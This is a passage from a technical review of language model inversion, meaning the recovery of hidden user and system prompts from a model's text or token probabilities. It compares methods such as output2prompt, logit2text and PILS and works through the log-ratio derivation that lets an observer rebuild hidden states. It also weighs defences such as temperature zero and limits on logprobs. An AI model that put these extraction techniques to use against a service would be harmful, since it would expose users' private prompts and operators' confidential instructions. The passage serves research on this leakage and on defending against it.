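| Search with GPT-3.5 | 5 | 230 queries per prompt | Llama 2 chat, GPT-3.5 | – | – |
| Invariant latent space | 1 | Target model's weights | Llama 2 chat | 41.8 | 10.4 |
| Previous-token prediction | 1 | Target model's tokenizer | Qwen3-0.6B chat | 63.1 | Unclear |

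The table's rows use different test prompts, and the last row has a much smaller target model, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. On answers from Llama 2 chat, previous-token prediction reached a BLEU of only 17, which Suhail and colleagues attribute to differences in vocabulary and architecture between the target and their Qwen-based inverter.

One of their examples suggests why a single response can be enough. The prompt was "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", and the response began by restating most of it. One of the seven reconstructions they sampled from the inverter matched the prompt exactly. Several others were also plausible questions about pricing, so an observer would still have to work out which one the user had typed.

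### Text alone at temperature zero

These results are relevant to Morris and colleagues' claim that the only foolproof protection is to return text alone and set the temperature to zero. Their paper gives conflicting advice about sampling. In a section on defences, they suggest random sampling, because an observer can use logit bias to rebuild the distribution from deterministic output. They suggest turning sampling off in the conclusion, since the distribution can also be rebuilt from samples.

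At temperature zero, output2prompt's main technique fails when the whole prompt is fixed, because all 64 answers would be the same. Zhang and colleagues obtained the exact-match rates of 21.1% and 41.0% at temperature 1.5, so those rates don't refute the claim.

The defence is much weaker for a system prompt, because the observer can ask different questions and get different answers at any temperature. For system prompts, Zhang and colleagues ask the target model to describe itself, list questions it can answer and so on. This is close to the case Morris and colleagues began with.

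For a fixed user prompt, the single-answer inverters are the better test. They recovered some prompts exactly, and lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.5 raised their BLEU scores. The comparison didn't include temperatures below 0.5, but there is little reason to expect recovery to drop sharply at zero, because a greedy answer contains no randomly chosen words. Skapars and colleagues recovered some very short prompts exactly from greedy text, using a search that relied on the model's weights.

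The 2023 text inverter's score of zero was weak evidence for the claim in any case. If the test had roughly 250 prompts, an inverter that recovers 1% of prompts would have scored zero about 8% of the time. The inverter also recovered many of the prompts' words, so the generated text alone would have revealed what most prompts were about.

In an extreme case from Li and Klabjan, a hidden instruction told the model to act as an artist who draws in text characters and to write nothing else. The observer had five identical drawings of a cat, with no words. Their search returned a request for a text drawing of a cat, which gets the task right but misses the general instruction to draw whatever the user names.

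Some prompts cannot be recovered from text generated at temperature zero. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective* gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to the answer "2". If the model outputs only that character, no inverter can tell the two prompts apart. Sampled answers might eventually differ, since the model's less likely continuations need not be the same for both prompts. Most of the protection comes from the answer being short, so a service that returns several paragraphs at temperature zero would get much less of it.

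## The view that probabilities over many steps say the most

Logit2text uses all the probabilities from one generation step, and output2prompt uses the words from many steps but no probabilities. Nazir and colleagues argue that an inverter should have the probabilities from many steps. The obstacle was the size of the input. *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the same work, points out that the input would grow to the vocabulary size multiplied by the number of steps. For 16 steps of Llama 2, that is 512,000 numbers per prompt.

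Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), avoids this by first compressing each next-token distribution. Most of the numbers in the distribution are redundant, and a short derivation shows why.

### Compressing the distribution

The target model computes its logits as $\ell = Wh$, where the final hidden state $h$ has $D$ entries (4,096 for Llama 2 7B). Let $w_i$ be the row of $W$ that belongs to token $i$, so that the token's logit is $w_i \cdot h$. The softmax function divides every $e^{\ell_i}$ by the same total $Z$, which gives

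$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log Z$$

$Z$ depends on all 32,000 logits, so an observer with only a few probabilities can't compute it directly. But subtracting the logprob of some reference token $r$ removes it:

$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_r} = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each of these log-ratios is a linear equation in the $D$ unknown entries of $h$. An observer who collects $D$ of them, which takes $D+1$ probabilities, has

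$$a = Ah$$

where $a$ is the list of log-ratios and the rows of $A$ are the differences $w_i - w_r$. If none of these rows is a combination of the others, $A$ has an inverse and $h = A^{-1}a$. The log-ratios then contain everything that the final hidden state contains. Every other probability can be computed from $h$, so for Llama 2 the observer can discard the remaining 27,903 without losing any information.

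Consider a toy model with $D = 2$ and four tokens, whose rows in $W$ are

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = (0, 1), \quad w_3 = (1, 1), \quad w_4 = (0, 0)$$

Suppose a prompt leads to $h = (\ln 2, \ln 3)$. The logits are $\ln 2$, $\ln 3$, $\ln 6$ and 0, their exponentials are 2, 3, 6 and 1, and the probabilities are therefore 2/12, 3/12, 6/12 and 1/12. An observer sees only the probabilities of tokens 1, 3 and 4, and uses token 4 as the reference:

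$$a = \begin{pmatrix} \ln 2 \\ \ln 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \ln 2 \\ \ln 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the observer knows $W$, subtracting the first entry of $a$ from the second gives $\ln 3$, which completes $h$. Token 2 must then be three times as likely as token 4, so the observer can work out token 2's probability, 3/12, without having seen it.

An observer who doesn't know $W$ can't undo the matrix, and so knows $h$ only up to a linear map. This matters little for training an inverter, which can learn to work from $a$ instead of $h$ as long as the observer uses the same tokens for every prompt, so that the same matrix applies each time.

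The compression fails if the chosen tokens have linearly dependent rows. If $w_3$ were $(2, 0)$, the log-ratio of token 3 would always be twice that of token 1, and the pair would contain no information about the second entry of $h$. In a real vocabulary, some rows may be nearly dependent. Part of $h$ then affects only tiny differences between log-ratios, which rounding can erase. Nazir and colleagues found that their inverter did better with $D + 100$ randomly chosen tokens than with the first $D$ tokens in the vocabulary. They suspect that some of those first tokens have nearly dependent rows.

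The reduction is larger for models with bigger vocabularies. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and its $D$ is around 4,600 by an outside estimate, so 21 steps of PILS need fewer logprobs than one step of logit2text. PILS still takes many queries if the observer has to find each logprob by adjusting logit biases. At 16 queries per logprob, one step of Llama 2 would take about 66,000 queries, and 32 steps would take about 2.1 million.

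### How PILS works

PILS uses the same T5-base model as the earlier inverters:

1. The target model answers the hidden prompt by greedy decoding. At each of $T$ steps, the observer records the log-ratios for the chosen tokens.
2. A small neural network, called an adapter, converts each list of about 4,200 log-ratios into a vector of 768 numbers, the size T5-base expects.
3. The $T$ vectors go into T5's encoder in order, as if they were a text of $T$ tokens, and the decoder writes the prompt.

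Logit2text spreads one distribution over 42 positions in the encoder's input, whereas PILS gives each distribution one position. The log-ratios preserve everything in the distribution, but the adapter may lose some of it because it reduces about 4,200 numbers to 768. Nazir and colleagues made the adapter nonlinear because a linear one would certainly lose information.

Each Llama 2 inverter trained for 100 passes over Instructions-2M, which took about a week on four graphics cards. The recorded outputs, covering 16 steps for each of 2 million prompts, took up more than 500 gigabytes even when compressed.

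A one-step version of PILS tests whether the compression hurts recovery, because it has the same information as logit2text in a different format. On the Llama 2 base model, one-step PILS recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly and logit2text recovered 26.6%. On the chat model, one-step PILS recovered 24.3%, against 17.0% for the standard logit2text and 23.4% for a version that Morris and colleagues had tuned for that model. (The standard version's BLEU on the chat model was 51.7, which is probably the source of the stray 52 in the 2023 paper.) So the compression doesn't seem to reduce recovery, and the shorter input may be slightly easier for an inverter to use.

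Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the sequence of distributions also determines the text. PILS's input therefore contains at least as much information about the prompt as the text of the same answer. It isn't guaranteed to contain as much as output2prompt's input, which consists of 64 different sampled answers.

### Results by number of steps

The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 chat that each inverter recovered exactly. Alpaca Code and Anthropic HH are the two sets of unfamiliar prompts.

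| Inverter | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Instructions-2M (%) | Alpaca Code (%) | Anthropic HH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILS | 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS | 32 | 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| output2prompt | 64 answers | 64 answers | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |

With one step, PILS is barely ahead of output2prompt on Instructions-2M and well behind it on Alpaca Code. With 16 steps, it recovers nearly twice as many of the Instructions-2M prompts, and the best version recovers more than half. The standard errors are at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large, but PILS also had far more training prompts than output2prompt.

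The other measures improved too. BLEU on Instructions-2M rose from 55.3 with one step to 79.4 with the best version, and token F1 rose from 72.9 to 88.9. So the reconstructions that weren't exact also got closer to the originals, on average.

On Anthropic HH, PILS recovers about eleven times as many prompts as output2prompt, but its best version still misses 87% of them. The tuned version of logit2text had already recovered 6.6% from one next-token distribution, the same share as PILS recovers with 16 steps. PILS also recovers far less of system prompts than of user prompts.

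To their surprise, Nazir and colleagues found that an inverter trained on 16 steps improved when given 32 at test time. They suggest that T5 learned to handle longer inputs during its original training on text. T5 also represents positions relative to one another, so a longer input uses no untrained position weights. The improvement eventually levels off, and inverters trained on a single step don't show it.

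The paper's abstract reports a gain of 5 to 27 points from doubling the steps. The exact-match gains in its tables range more widely, from 0.2 points for Llama 3 Instruct on Anthropic HH to 33.3 for Llama 2 chat on Alpaca Code.

### Why later steps help

PILS recovered the test prompt "Tell me about a time you felt afraid" word for word. Llama 2 chat had replied to it that it was just an AI and didn't "have personal experiences or emotions, including fear".

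Nazir and colleagues gave the inverter one step of this output, then two, and so on up to 23, and recorded the probability it assigned to each word of the true prompt. A few steps were enough to recover much of the prompt, but "felt" and "afraid" took more. "Afraid" became recoverable when the target model produced the related word "fear", and "felt" when it produced "have", which is neither a repetition nor a synonym of "felt".

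The distribution at that step may have included "feel" among the likely alternatives to "have", though this is a guess. If it did, an inverter with the probabilities could use a clue from a later step that never appears in the answer.

The first word of a target model's answer need not depend on every detail of the prompt. Many answers from Llama 2 chat begin with "Sure" or with a statement that it is an AI. A detail near the end of the prompt may hardly affect the probabilities for the first word, but strongly affect them once the answer reaches that detail. In the two examples that Nazir and colleagues plot, the inverter recovered the whole prompt only after 22 steps in one and 18 in the other, even though it had trained on 16.

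### Echo as a rival explanation

Target models often repeat or paraphrase their prompts, which is called echo. Nazir and colleagues give echo as one reason why more steps help. But echo also appears in the generated text. If echo explains the whole gain, PILS does better with more steps because it gets more of the answer's words, and the probabilities at the later steps add little beyond those words.

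In many of their published examples, the answer echoes the prompt. When asked how the rise of streaming services had impacted the music industry, Llama 2 chat began with a slight rewording of the question: "The rise of streaming services has had a significant impact on the music industry".

Echo could also explain the jump on Alpaca Code between 16 and 32 steps. One prompt asks for a Python script "to find the average of numbers stored in an array". The answer begins with "Sure!" and a sentence that restates the request almost word for word. If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the first 16 tokens stop just before "an array", so an inverter would need more than 16 steps to get the echo of the prompt's last words, and 32 would be enough. Many coding answers open this way, so this could easily happen across the test set.

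Text inverters also seem to rely on echo. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective*, words that occur in both the prompt and the answer received 1.46 times the inverter's average attention without the trained encoder and 1.70 times with it. The increase is consistent with the encoder having learned to favour echoed words, although attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

Still, echo can't account for everything PILS recovers. The one-step version recovered 24.3% of prompts from a distribution that the target model computed before generating any text, so echo in the generated text can explain only the rise from 24.3% to 51.1%.

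Text inverters also recover much less from a single answer, even when the answer is long. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested them on answers of up to 256 tokens, four times the longest output that PILS received, but the best inverter recovered only about a tenth of the prompts exactly. These tests used different prompts and much less training data than the PILS tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the probabilities themselves help.

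Individual reconstructions give mixed evidence, and a reconstruction can omit a word from the prompt even when the answer repeats it. One prompt was an instruction to edit a code snippet in Python "to remove any errors and improve readability". The target model's answer included the phrase "identify any errors", but the reconstruction mentioned only readability.

Another prompt was a request for an email to a friend about vacation plans, and one of its sentences started with a lower-case letter. The reconstruction included the email, the friend, the vacation and the request for advice, all of which were also apparent in the answer. It also had a sentence starting with a lower-case letter, although the answer was properly capitalised. The probabilities may have contained some trace of the careless typing, or the inverter may have learned that requests like this one tend to come from a carelessly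 typed part of its training data.

A direct test would be to train the same T5 model on the same prompts and greedy answers, once with the probabilities and once with only the text. Nazir and colleagues don't report this comparison. Most likely, many of the prompt's words can be recovered because the answer repeats them, and the probabilities help with the exact wording, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

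### Base models, chat models and Llama 3

If echoing the prompt helps recovery, then recovery should depend on how the target model was trained to respond. A base model often continues a prompt by repeating it. Nazir and colleagues argue that chat models are harder to invert because post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, discourages repeating text word for word.

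The table gives PILS's exact-match rates with 1, 16 and 32 steps at test time. The inverters tested with 16 and 32 steps were all trained on 16 steps.

| Target model | Instructions-2M (%) | Alpaca Code (%) | Anthropic HH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 27.0 / 44.7 / 51.2 | 9.1 / 34.6 / 48.1 | 4.1 / 27.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama 2 chat | 24.3 / 40.5 / 45.4 | 3.2 / 23.4 / 56.7 | 1.5 / 6.6 / 9.9 |
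| Llama 3 Instruct | – / 30.2 / 32.6 | – / 12.1 / 21.6 | – / 4.9 / 5.1 |

On Anthropic HH, the gap between the two Llama 2 models grows from 2.6 points with one step to 25.5 with 32 steps. This fits the idea that the base model's advantage comes mainly from the text it generates, since the gap is small before it has generated any.

Refusals probably widen the gap further. When one of these prompts asked about killing a person, Llama 2 chat began with a stock refusal and didn't mention the topic until around 30 tokens into its answer. An inverter given 16 steps would have received only wording that fits a refusal of almost any request.

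Alpaca Code fits this account less well. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 56.7% of the prompts to the chat model and 48.1% of those to the base model, a difference of nearly four standard errors. This may be because the chat model tends to restate a request before answering it. Post-training can thus teach a model to restate its prompt while discouraging word-for-word repetition.

Morris and colleagues claimed in 2023 that post-training interferes less with inversion from probabilities than with requests for the model to repeat its prompt. Later results support this for ordinary prompts. On Instructions-2M, requests to repeat the prompt never recovered one exactly from the chat model. Output2prompt's exact-match rate was about half as high on the chat model as on the base model, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the base model's text leaks more of the prompt. With 32 steps, PILS's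 rate was only about a ninth lower on the chat model. Post-training interfered much more with PILS on Anthropic HH, where its rate was almost three quarters lower on the chat model than on the base model.

The results for Llama 3 Instruct are lower still on all three sets. Nazir and colleagues hypothesize that its more robust post-training for safety and instruction-following makes it harder to invert, and they present the results as preliminary.

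Several other differences could explain the drop. The Llama 3 inverter trained for 50 passes over the data, half as many as the Llama 2 inverters. The target model was also newer and slightly larger, and its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens was four times the size of Llama 2's. Most importantly, the experiments didn't include a Llama 3 base model. If its prompts were just as hard to recover, post-training couldn't be the cause.

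*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* also reports lower scores for newer models. Its inverter, trained on answers from Llama 2 7B chat, had a BLEU of 40.4 on Llama 2 13B, 29.4 on Llama 3 8B and 27.0 on Qwen2 7B. The newer models may have been harder to invert, or their answers may have differed more from the ones the encoder had learned to interpret, since it had no further training for any of these models. PILS also transfers poorly between models.

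The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from Suhail and colleagues, who tested a text-only method, previous-token prediction, on the base and chat versions of Qwen3-0.6B. The chat version was much easier to invert, with a BLEU score of 63.1 compared with 40.6 for the base version, and a token F1 of 63.6 compared with 33.1. They conclude that instruction tuning seems to make inversion easier.

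Their test used only 100 prompts and a very small target model, but the BLEU gap is more than three standard errors. A base model may drift away from the subject of a question, while a chat model tends to stay on it and restate part of the question, which would help an inverter that has only one response. Post-training therefore probably makes prompts harder to recover when it trains the model to refuse in stock wording, and easier when it trains the model to answer directly and begin by restating the question.

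## Whether the top few probabilities are enough

Logit2text and PILS both need thousands of probabilities from every generation step. A commercial API may return only those of the few most likely next tokens. If the API also lets users raise or lower the probability of particular tokens, an observer may be able to recover the rest through repeated queries. Otherwise, the observer has only the top few.

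### What OpenAI's services return

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, gives a maximum of five top logprobs per generated token, which later rose to 20. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports in the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* that a request for 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025.

By late 2026, OpenAI's most capable models returned no logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support that setting, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and OpenAI lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra too. Developers can presumably still get top logprobs from the last three models, since OpenAI's *Create a model response* includes them among the optional outputs.

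The same rule covers temperature. An observer therefore can't raise the temperature of GPT-6 Astra to 1.5, the setting behind output2prompt's main results.

OpenAI is also retiring older models that answer without reasoning. Its *Create chat completion* gives shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4.1 nano and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and the full-size GPT-4.1. All of this applies only to OpenAI's models, because other companies set their own rules.

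### Training on the top k

Ten million distributions over 32,000 tokens take up 1.28 terabytes at 32 bits per number, so Morris and colleagues tested whether an inverter needs the full distributions. They trained inverters with different values of k, keeping the k highest probabilities in each vector and setting every other entry to the minimum value, which left the vector's length unchanged. The runs were small, with 1 million training prompts, sequences of at most 16 tokens and 40 passes over the data.

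| Probabilities kept (k) | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| All | 38.5 | 60.1 |

On average, the top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability, but an inverter given only those loses almost half its BLEU score. With the top 10,000, it still loses 7.8 points, or nearly four standard errors.

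The rows for k = 1 and k = 10 are identical, including their standard errors. Ten likely tokens should provide at least a little more information than one, so both inverters probably made no use of their input and produced much the same generic prompt every time, though the match could also be a copying error. The projection design that failed in the same series of small trials had similar scores, with a BLEU of 4.1 and a token F1 of 15.5. An inverter that has learned only what prompts look like may get a BLEU of about 4.

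If so, the score for k = 10 is weak evidence of how much the top ten probabilities reveal about the prompt, because the input format made them very hard to use. The inverter has to learn from examples which token each position in the vector stands for, and with k = 10 an average position has a real value in only one prompt out of 3,200. That is about 300 examples per token in a million prompts, and far fewer for rare tokens. A pretrained model like T5 could probably use the ten tokens more easily if they were given as words, with their probabilities beside them.

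In one of Morris and colleagues' baselines, GPT-4 was given a list of the 100 most likely tokens, written as words, and had to guess the prompt. Its guesses were poor, with a BLEU of 6.1 even for the chat model, but it saw only three worked examples. A trained inverter might do much better with the same lists.

However, the lists suggest that the task is hard. One example prompt contains the premise "Dancer striking a beautiful pose on a basketball court", the hypothesis that the dancer is outside, and a question about whether the hypothesis follows. The list starts with "whether", "conclus" and "definit", which are good clues to the type of question. "Outside" is 76th, and none of the 100 tokens in the list suggests a dancer or basketball. For a prompt about diet sodas, the list begins with a comma, "but" and "they". The most likely tokens mostly reflect what could come next in the sentence,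 which may have little to do with the prompt's subject.

### Do the unlikely tokens hold the prompt?

Morris and colleagues conclude that there is "significant information in the tails", meaning the probabilities of unlikely tokens. This would explain why a vector with 98% of the probability does so much worse than the full one. It also fits their synonym experiment, where changing a word early in a passage still affected many small probabilities long afterwards.

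The compression theorem of Nazir and colleagues suggests a different explanation. For Llama 2 7B, any 4,097 suitable logprobs determine all the others. The top 10,000 are more than twice as many, so in exact arithmetic they should determine the 22,000 missing entries. The logprobs of unlikely tokens do contain information about the prompt, but the top 10,000 already contain it. Any loss at k = 10,000 must then come from rounding or from the inverter, unless the rows of $W$ for the top 10,000 tokens happen to include too few linearly independent ones.

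The truncation scores may not be for Llama 2. The table's caption gives the full input size as 32,000, Llama 2's vocabulary size. But the full-vector scores, 38.5 and 60.1, match those that Morris and colleagues report for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a vocabulary of 50,257. The argument about k = 10,000 works for both models, because the smallest GPT-2 has a $D$ of only 768. The target matters at k = 1,000, because 1,000 logprobs are too few to determine Llama 2's hidden state but more than the 769 required for GPT-2's. If the target was GPT-2, even the drop from 38.5 to 21.4 is a failure to use available information.

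One-step PILS matched logit2text on the base model using the probabilities of only about an eighth of Llama 2's vocabulary, chosen at random. This is the best experimental support for redundancy, since it means an inverter can do as well without seven eighths of the distribution.

This doesn't fully answer whether the top 10,000 probabilities are enough, because PILS uses the same tokens for every prompt and the top 10,000 change from prompt to prompt. An observer who knows the matrix $W$ can still solve for the hidden state, but an inverter without access to $W$ must handle a different set of missing probabilities each time. The most likely tokens may also be more similar to one another than random tokens are, which would make their rows in $W$ closer to linearly dependent.

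Rounding could make this worse. Morris and colleagues trained their main inverters in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced 1/16 apart. Ignoring the sign, the logprob of any token with a probability between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 9 million falls in this range. If a small edit to the prompt changes such probabilities by 1%, their logprobs move by 0.01, and the stored value changes for only about one token in six. Across a whole vocabulary, thousands of values still change, and an inverter can average over them. The redundant entries thus work like repeated measurements of the same hidden state, and removing them makes the estimate less accurate even if no single entry contains unique information.

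It is unclear how much rounding matters in practice. When Morris and colleagues switched to 32-bit numbers, BLEU on the full vector rose from 38.5 to 39.7, less than one standard error. They report no 32-bit run with truncated vectors, where rounding might matter more because there are fewer values to average over.

A more direct test would be to compute the hidden state from the top 10,000 logprobs, using the target model's $W$, and train an inverter on the result. If this inverter did as well as one trained on the full vector, the remaining logprobs would have added nothing.

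### Removing and distorting entries

Morris and colleagues also tested an inverter trained on complete distributions by giving it altered ones. In one set of tests, they kept only the top k, bottom k or a random k entries, with k ranging from 1 to 32,000, and replaced the others with the mean.

Keeping the top entries worked best, and keeping the bottom entries worked only slightly better than keeping random ones. This is some evidence against the view that information about the prompt is mainly in the tails, since the bottom entries should then have been the best to keep. In all three cases, recovery was poor until almost the whole distribution was kept.

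This inverter fails with random entries, whereas PILS loses nothing with a random eighth of the vocabulary, probably because the two were trained differently. PILS is trained on the reduced input, but this inverter was trained on 32,000 real values and then tested with thousands of them replaced by the mean. Its failure shows how badly it handles unfamiliar input and tells us little about what the remaining entries contain.

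Morris and colleagues also tested whether common sampling settings could defend against prompt recovery. They changed the temperature, cut the distribution to the top k tokens, or applied top-p, which keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Recovery from the Llama 2 base model got worse in every case. With top-k and top-p, the inverter again needed nearly the entire distribution to perform well.

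The inverter did best at a temperature of 1 and worse on either side, although a moderate change of temperature removes no information apart from rounding. A temperature of $T$ divides every log-ratio between token probabilities by $T$, so an observer who knows $T$ can multiply the log-ratios by $T$ to recover the original distribution. Because the score can fall without a loss of information, a lower score after truncation doesn't show that the missing entries held information the remaining ones lacked.

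These settings are poor defences for the same reason. Someone who knows that a service uses a temperature of 0.7 can undo the scaling, or train an inverter on distributions produced at 0.7.

### Why 10 or 20 is different from 10,000

The redundancy argument doesn't help an observer who gets only the 20 logprobs that OpenAI's services have offered. Twenty logprobs give 19 log-ratios, each of which is one linear equation in the entries of the hidden state $h$. In Llama 2 7B, $h$ has 4,096 entries, so it can vary in 4,077 independent directions without changing any of the 19 log-ratios. The observer also knows that all the probabilities add up to 1, which gives one more equation.

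In the toy model from the explanation of PILS, swapping the two entries of the hidden state, from $(\ln 2, \ln 3)$ to $(\ln 3, \ln 2)$, swaps the probabilities of tokens 1 and 2 but leaves token 3, the most likely one, at 6/12. An observer who sees only the top probability therefore can't tell the two hidden states apart, even if they know all of $W$.

The identities of the top tokens help a little more. If token $m$ is the last one on the list, then every token $j$ that isn't on the list must be less likely (or equally likely), so

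$$(w_j - w_m) \cdot h \le 0$$

For Llama 2 and a list of 20, this gives 31,980 inequalities. They rule out many hidden states but still leave more than one possible. In the toy model, learning that token 2 comes second would be enough to choose between the two candidates above.

The equation count explains only why the guarantee disappears with 20 logprobs, which may still be enough to identify a prompt. The observer needs the prompt rather than $h$ itself, and only a tiny fraction of possible hidden states come from prompts that someone would write. Twenty token identities at 15 bits each and 20 values at 16 bits each could hold up to 620 bits, while a 20-token prompt takes at most 300. The actual information must be much lower than 620 bits, because many different prompts have similar likely next tokens. In theory, nothing is missing from 10,000 logprobs, but 20 could reveal anything from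 a rough idea of the subject to the exact wording, and the 2023 test at k = 10 was too flawed to narrow this down.

### The top few over many steps

Later steps might make up for the short lists, because they can reveal details of the prompt that the first step doesn't. With 20 logprobs from each of 32 steps, an observer has 640 values, while PILS reads about 134,000 over the same number of steps, roughly 200 times as many. The extra steps don't improve the ratio of equations to unknowns, since each step has its own hidden state, but all of those hidden states depend on the same prompt.

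A search found no 2025 or 2026 test of an inverter trained on top-k logprobs from many steps. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* names full next-token distributions and generated text as the primary forms of evidence. In July 2026, Suhail and colleagues reviewed earlier inverters and described methods based on predictive distributions, internal states and text, but none based on short lists of likely tokens.

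Skapars and colleagues come closest. They test combinations of the top few logits and up to 100 output tokens, but their search requires the target model's weights.

Like PILS's input, top-20 lists from greedy decoding contain the generated text, so an ideal inverter would recover at least as much from them as from that text alone. The lists also include likely words that the model didn't choose. Recovery from top-20 lists over 32 steps should thus be somewhere between recovery from one written answer and the 47% exact match that PILS reaches with 32 steps on Llama 2 chat. Someone would have to train an inverter to find out where in that wide range recovery falls.

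## Whether the comparisons are like for like

Most of the evidence for the three views comes from comparing inverters' scores, but the inverters differ in much more than the outputs they read. The table gives the conditions behind their scores on held-out Instructions-2M prompts to Llama 2 chat.

| Inverter | Input per prompt | Training prompts | Passes | Decoding | Exact match (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
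| logit2text, standard version | 1 distribution of 32,000 probabilities | About 2 million | 100 | None | 17.0 | 51.7 |
| logit2text, tuned version | 1 distribution of 32,000 probabilities | About 2 million | 100 | None | 23.4 | 58.3 |
| logit2text, 2024 comparison | 1 distribution of 32,000 probabilities | About 2 million | 100 | None | 26.6 | 53.4 |
| output2prompt | 64 answers of up to 64 tokens | 30,000 | 3 | Sampling at temperature 1.5 | 21.1 | 56.8 |
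| PILS, 1 step | About 4,200 log-ratios | 2 million | 100 | Greedy | 24.3 | 55.3 |
| PILS, 64 steps | 64 sets of about 4,200 log-ratios | 2 million | 100 | Greedy | 51.1 | 79.4 |

Output2prompt processed 90,000 training examples (30,000 prompts in 3 passes), while PILS processed 200 million, over 2,000 times as many. But output2prompt gets 64 answers to each prompt, and PILS gets only one. The first difference favors PILS and the second favors output2prompt, both by unknown amounts, so the 30-point gap in exact match between output2prompt and the best version of PILS doesn't measure how much the probabilities help.

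### Three scores for logit2text

Logit2text appears three times in the table because three groups report different scores for it, although the target model, the collection of prompts and the method are nominally the same. Nazir and colleagues report 17.0% for the standard version, Morris and colleagues 23.4% for the version tuned for the chat model, and Zhang and colleagues 26.6%.

Chance explains only part of the spread. The standard errors are consistent with tests of about 200 prompts for the 17.0% score, 250 for the 23.4% and 1,000 for the 26.6%. The two higher scores are about one standard error apart, but the lowest and highest are more than three apart. BLEU also ranks the versions differently, since the version with the highest exact match scores almost five BLEU points below the tuned version.

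Output2prompt's 21.1% is 4.1 points above the lowest score for logit2text and 5.5 points below the highest. Whether text or probabilities appear to give more exact matches on the chat model therefore depends on which paper the baseline comes from. Since one method's scores can differ by nearly ten points between papers, a smaller gap between two methods in different papers is weak evidence that one input reveals more of the prompt than the other.

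PILS with 64 steps leads whichever of these figures it is compared with, but the size of its lead changes. Nazir and colleagues compare its 51.1% with the tuned logit2text's 23%, a ratio of 2.2. The same 51.1% is 1.9 times Zhang and colleagues' figure and 3 times the standard version's.

Tuning makes a bigger relative difference on unfamiliar prompts. The standard logit2text recovers 2.5% of Alpaca Code prompts and 2.0% of Anthropic HH prompts exactly, while the tuned version recovers 8.2% and 6.6%. Both take the same kind of distribution from the same target model as input, so the inverter alone can account for a more than threefold difference in recovery.

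### What the data-processing inequality rules out

The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, settles part of the question without experiments. It states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else, even if the processing includes random choices, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with that other thing.

Let $X$ be the prompt, $P_1$ the first next-token distribution and $Y_1$ the first generated token. The target model draws $Y_1$ from $P_1$ without using the prompt again, so

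$$I(X; Y_1) \le I(X; P_1)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. One token therefore can't reveal more about the prompt than the distribution it came from.

For a longer answer, the second distribution $P_2$ depends on the prompt and on which token came first. An observer needs to know that token to interpret $P_2$ fully, so the general inequality includes the tokens on both sides:

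$$I(X; Y_1, \dots, Y_T) \le I(X; P_1, Y_1, \dots, P_T, Y_T)$$

An observer can't recover more of a prompt from generated text alone than from the same text together with the probabilities at every step, because someone who has both can always ignore the probabilities.

The inequality doesn't rank the first distribution against the whole text. $Y_2$ comes from $P_2$, and the target model uses the prompt again to compute $P_2$. Suppose a model starts every answer with "Sure", with a probability of 100%, and then repeats the prompt. Its first distribution is the same for every prompt and reveals nothing, while its text reveals everything. But a model that answers "2" to both "1+1" and "3-1" may give slightly different probabilities to the other tokens, in which case the distribution reveals more than the text. (If different prompts always lead to different hidden states, as some theoretical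 work claims, the first distribution would identify the prompt in exact arithmetic, and text could at best equal it.)

So Zhang and colleagues can claim without contradiction that enough outputs contain more information than one set of logits. Their 64 answers, of 64 tokens each, all start from the same distribution and then diverge, so they come from as many as 4,033 distributions, of which logit2text uses only one. The inequality doesn't rank output2prompt against PILS either, because the distributions that PILS uses belong to a single greedy answer, which may differ from all 64 sampled ones.

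### How much the outputs could hold

Another possible reason for the losses is that some outputs are simply too small to contain a prompt. A choice among 32,000 tokens takes at most $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits, which gives the following upper limits:

| Quantity | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|
| Prompt of 64 tokens | 958 |
| One output token | 15 |
| One answer of 64 tokens | 958 |
| 64 answers of 64 tokens each | About 61,300 |
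| One final hidden state, 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each | About 65,500 |

A single output token can't hold enough information to identify most prompts, but the other outputs can. Output2prompt's 64 answers and the hidden state behind logit2text's single distribution happen to have nearly the same upper limit on the information they can hold, more than 60 times what a 64-token prompt could need.

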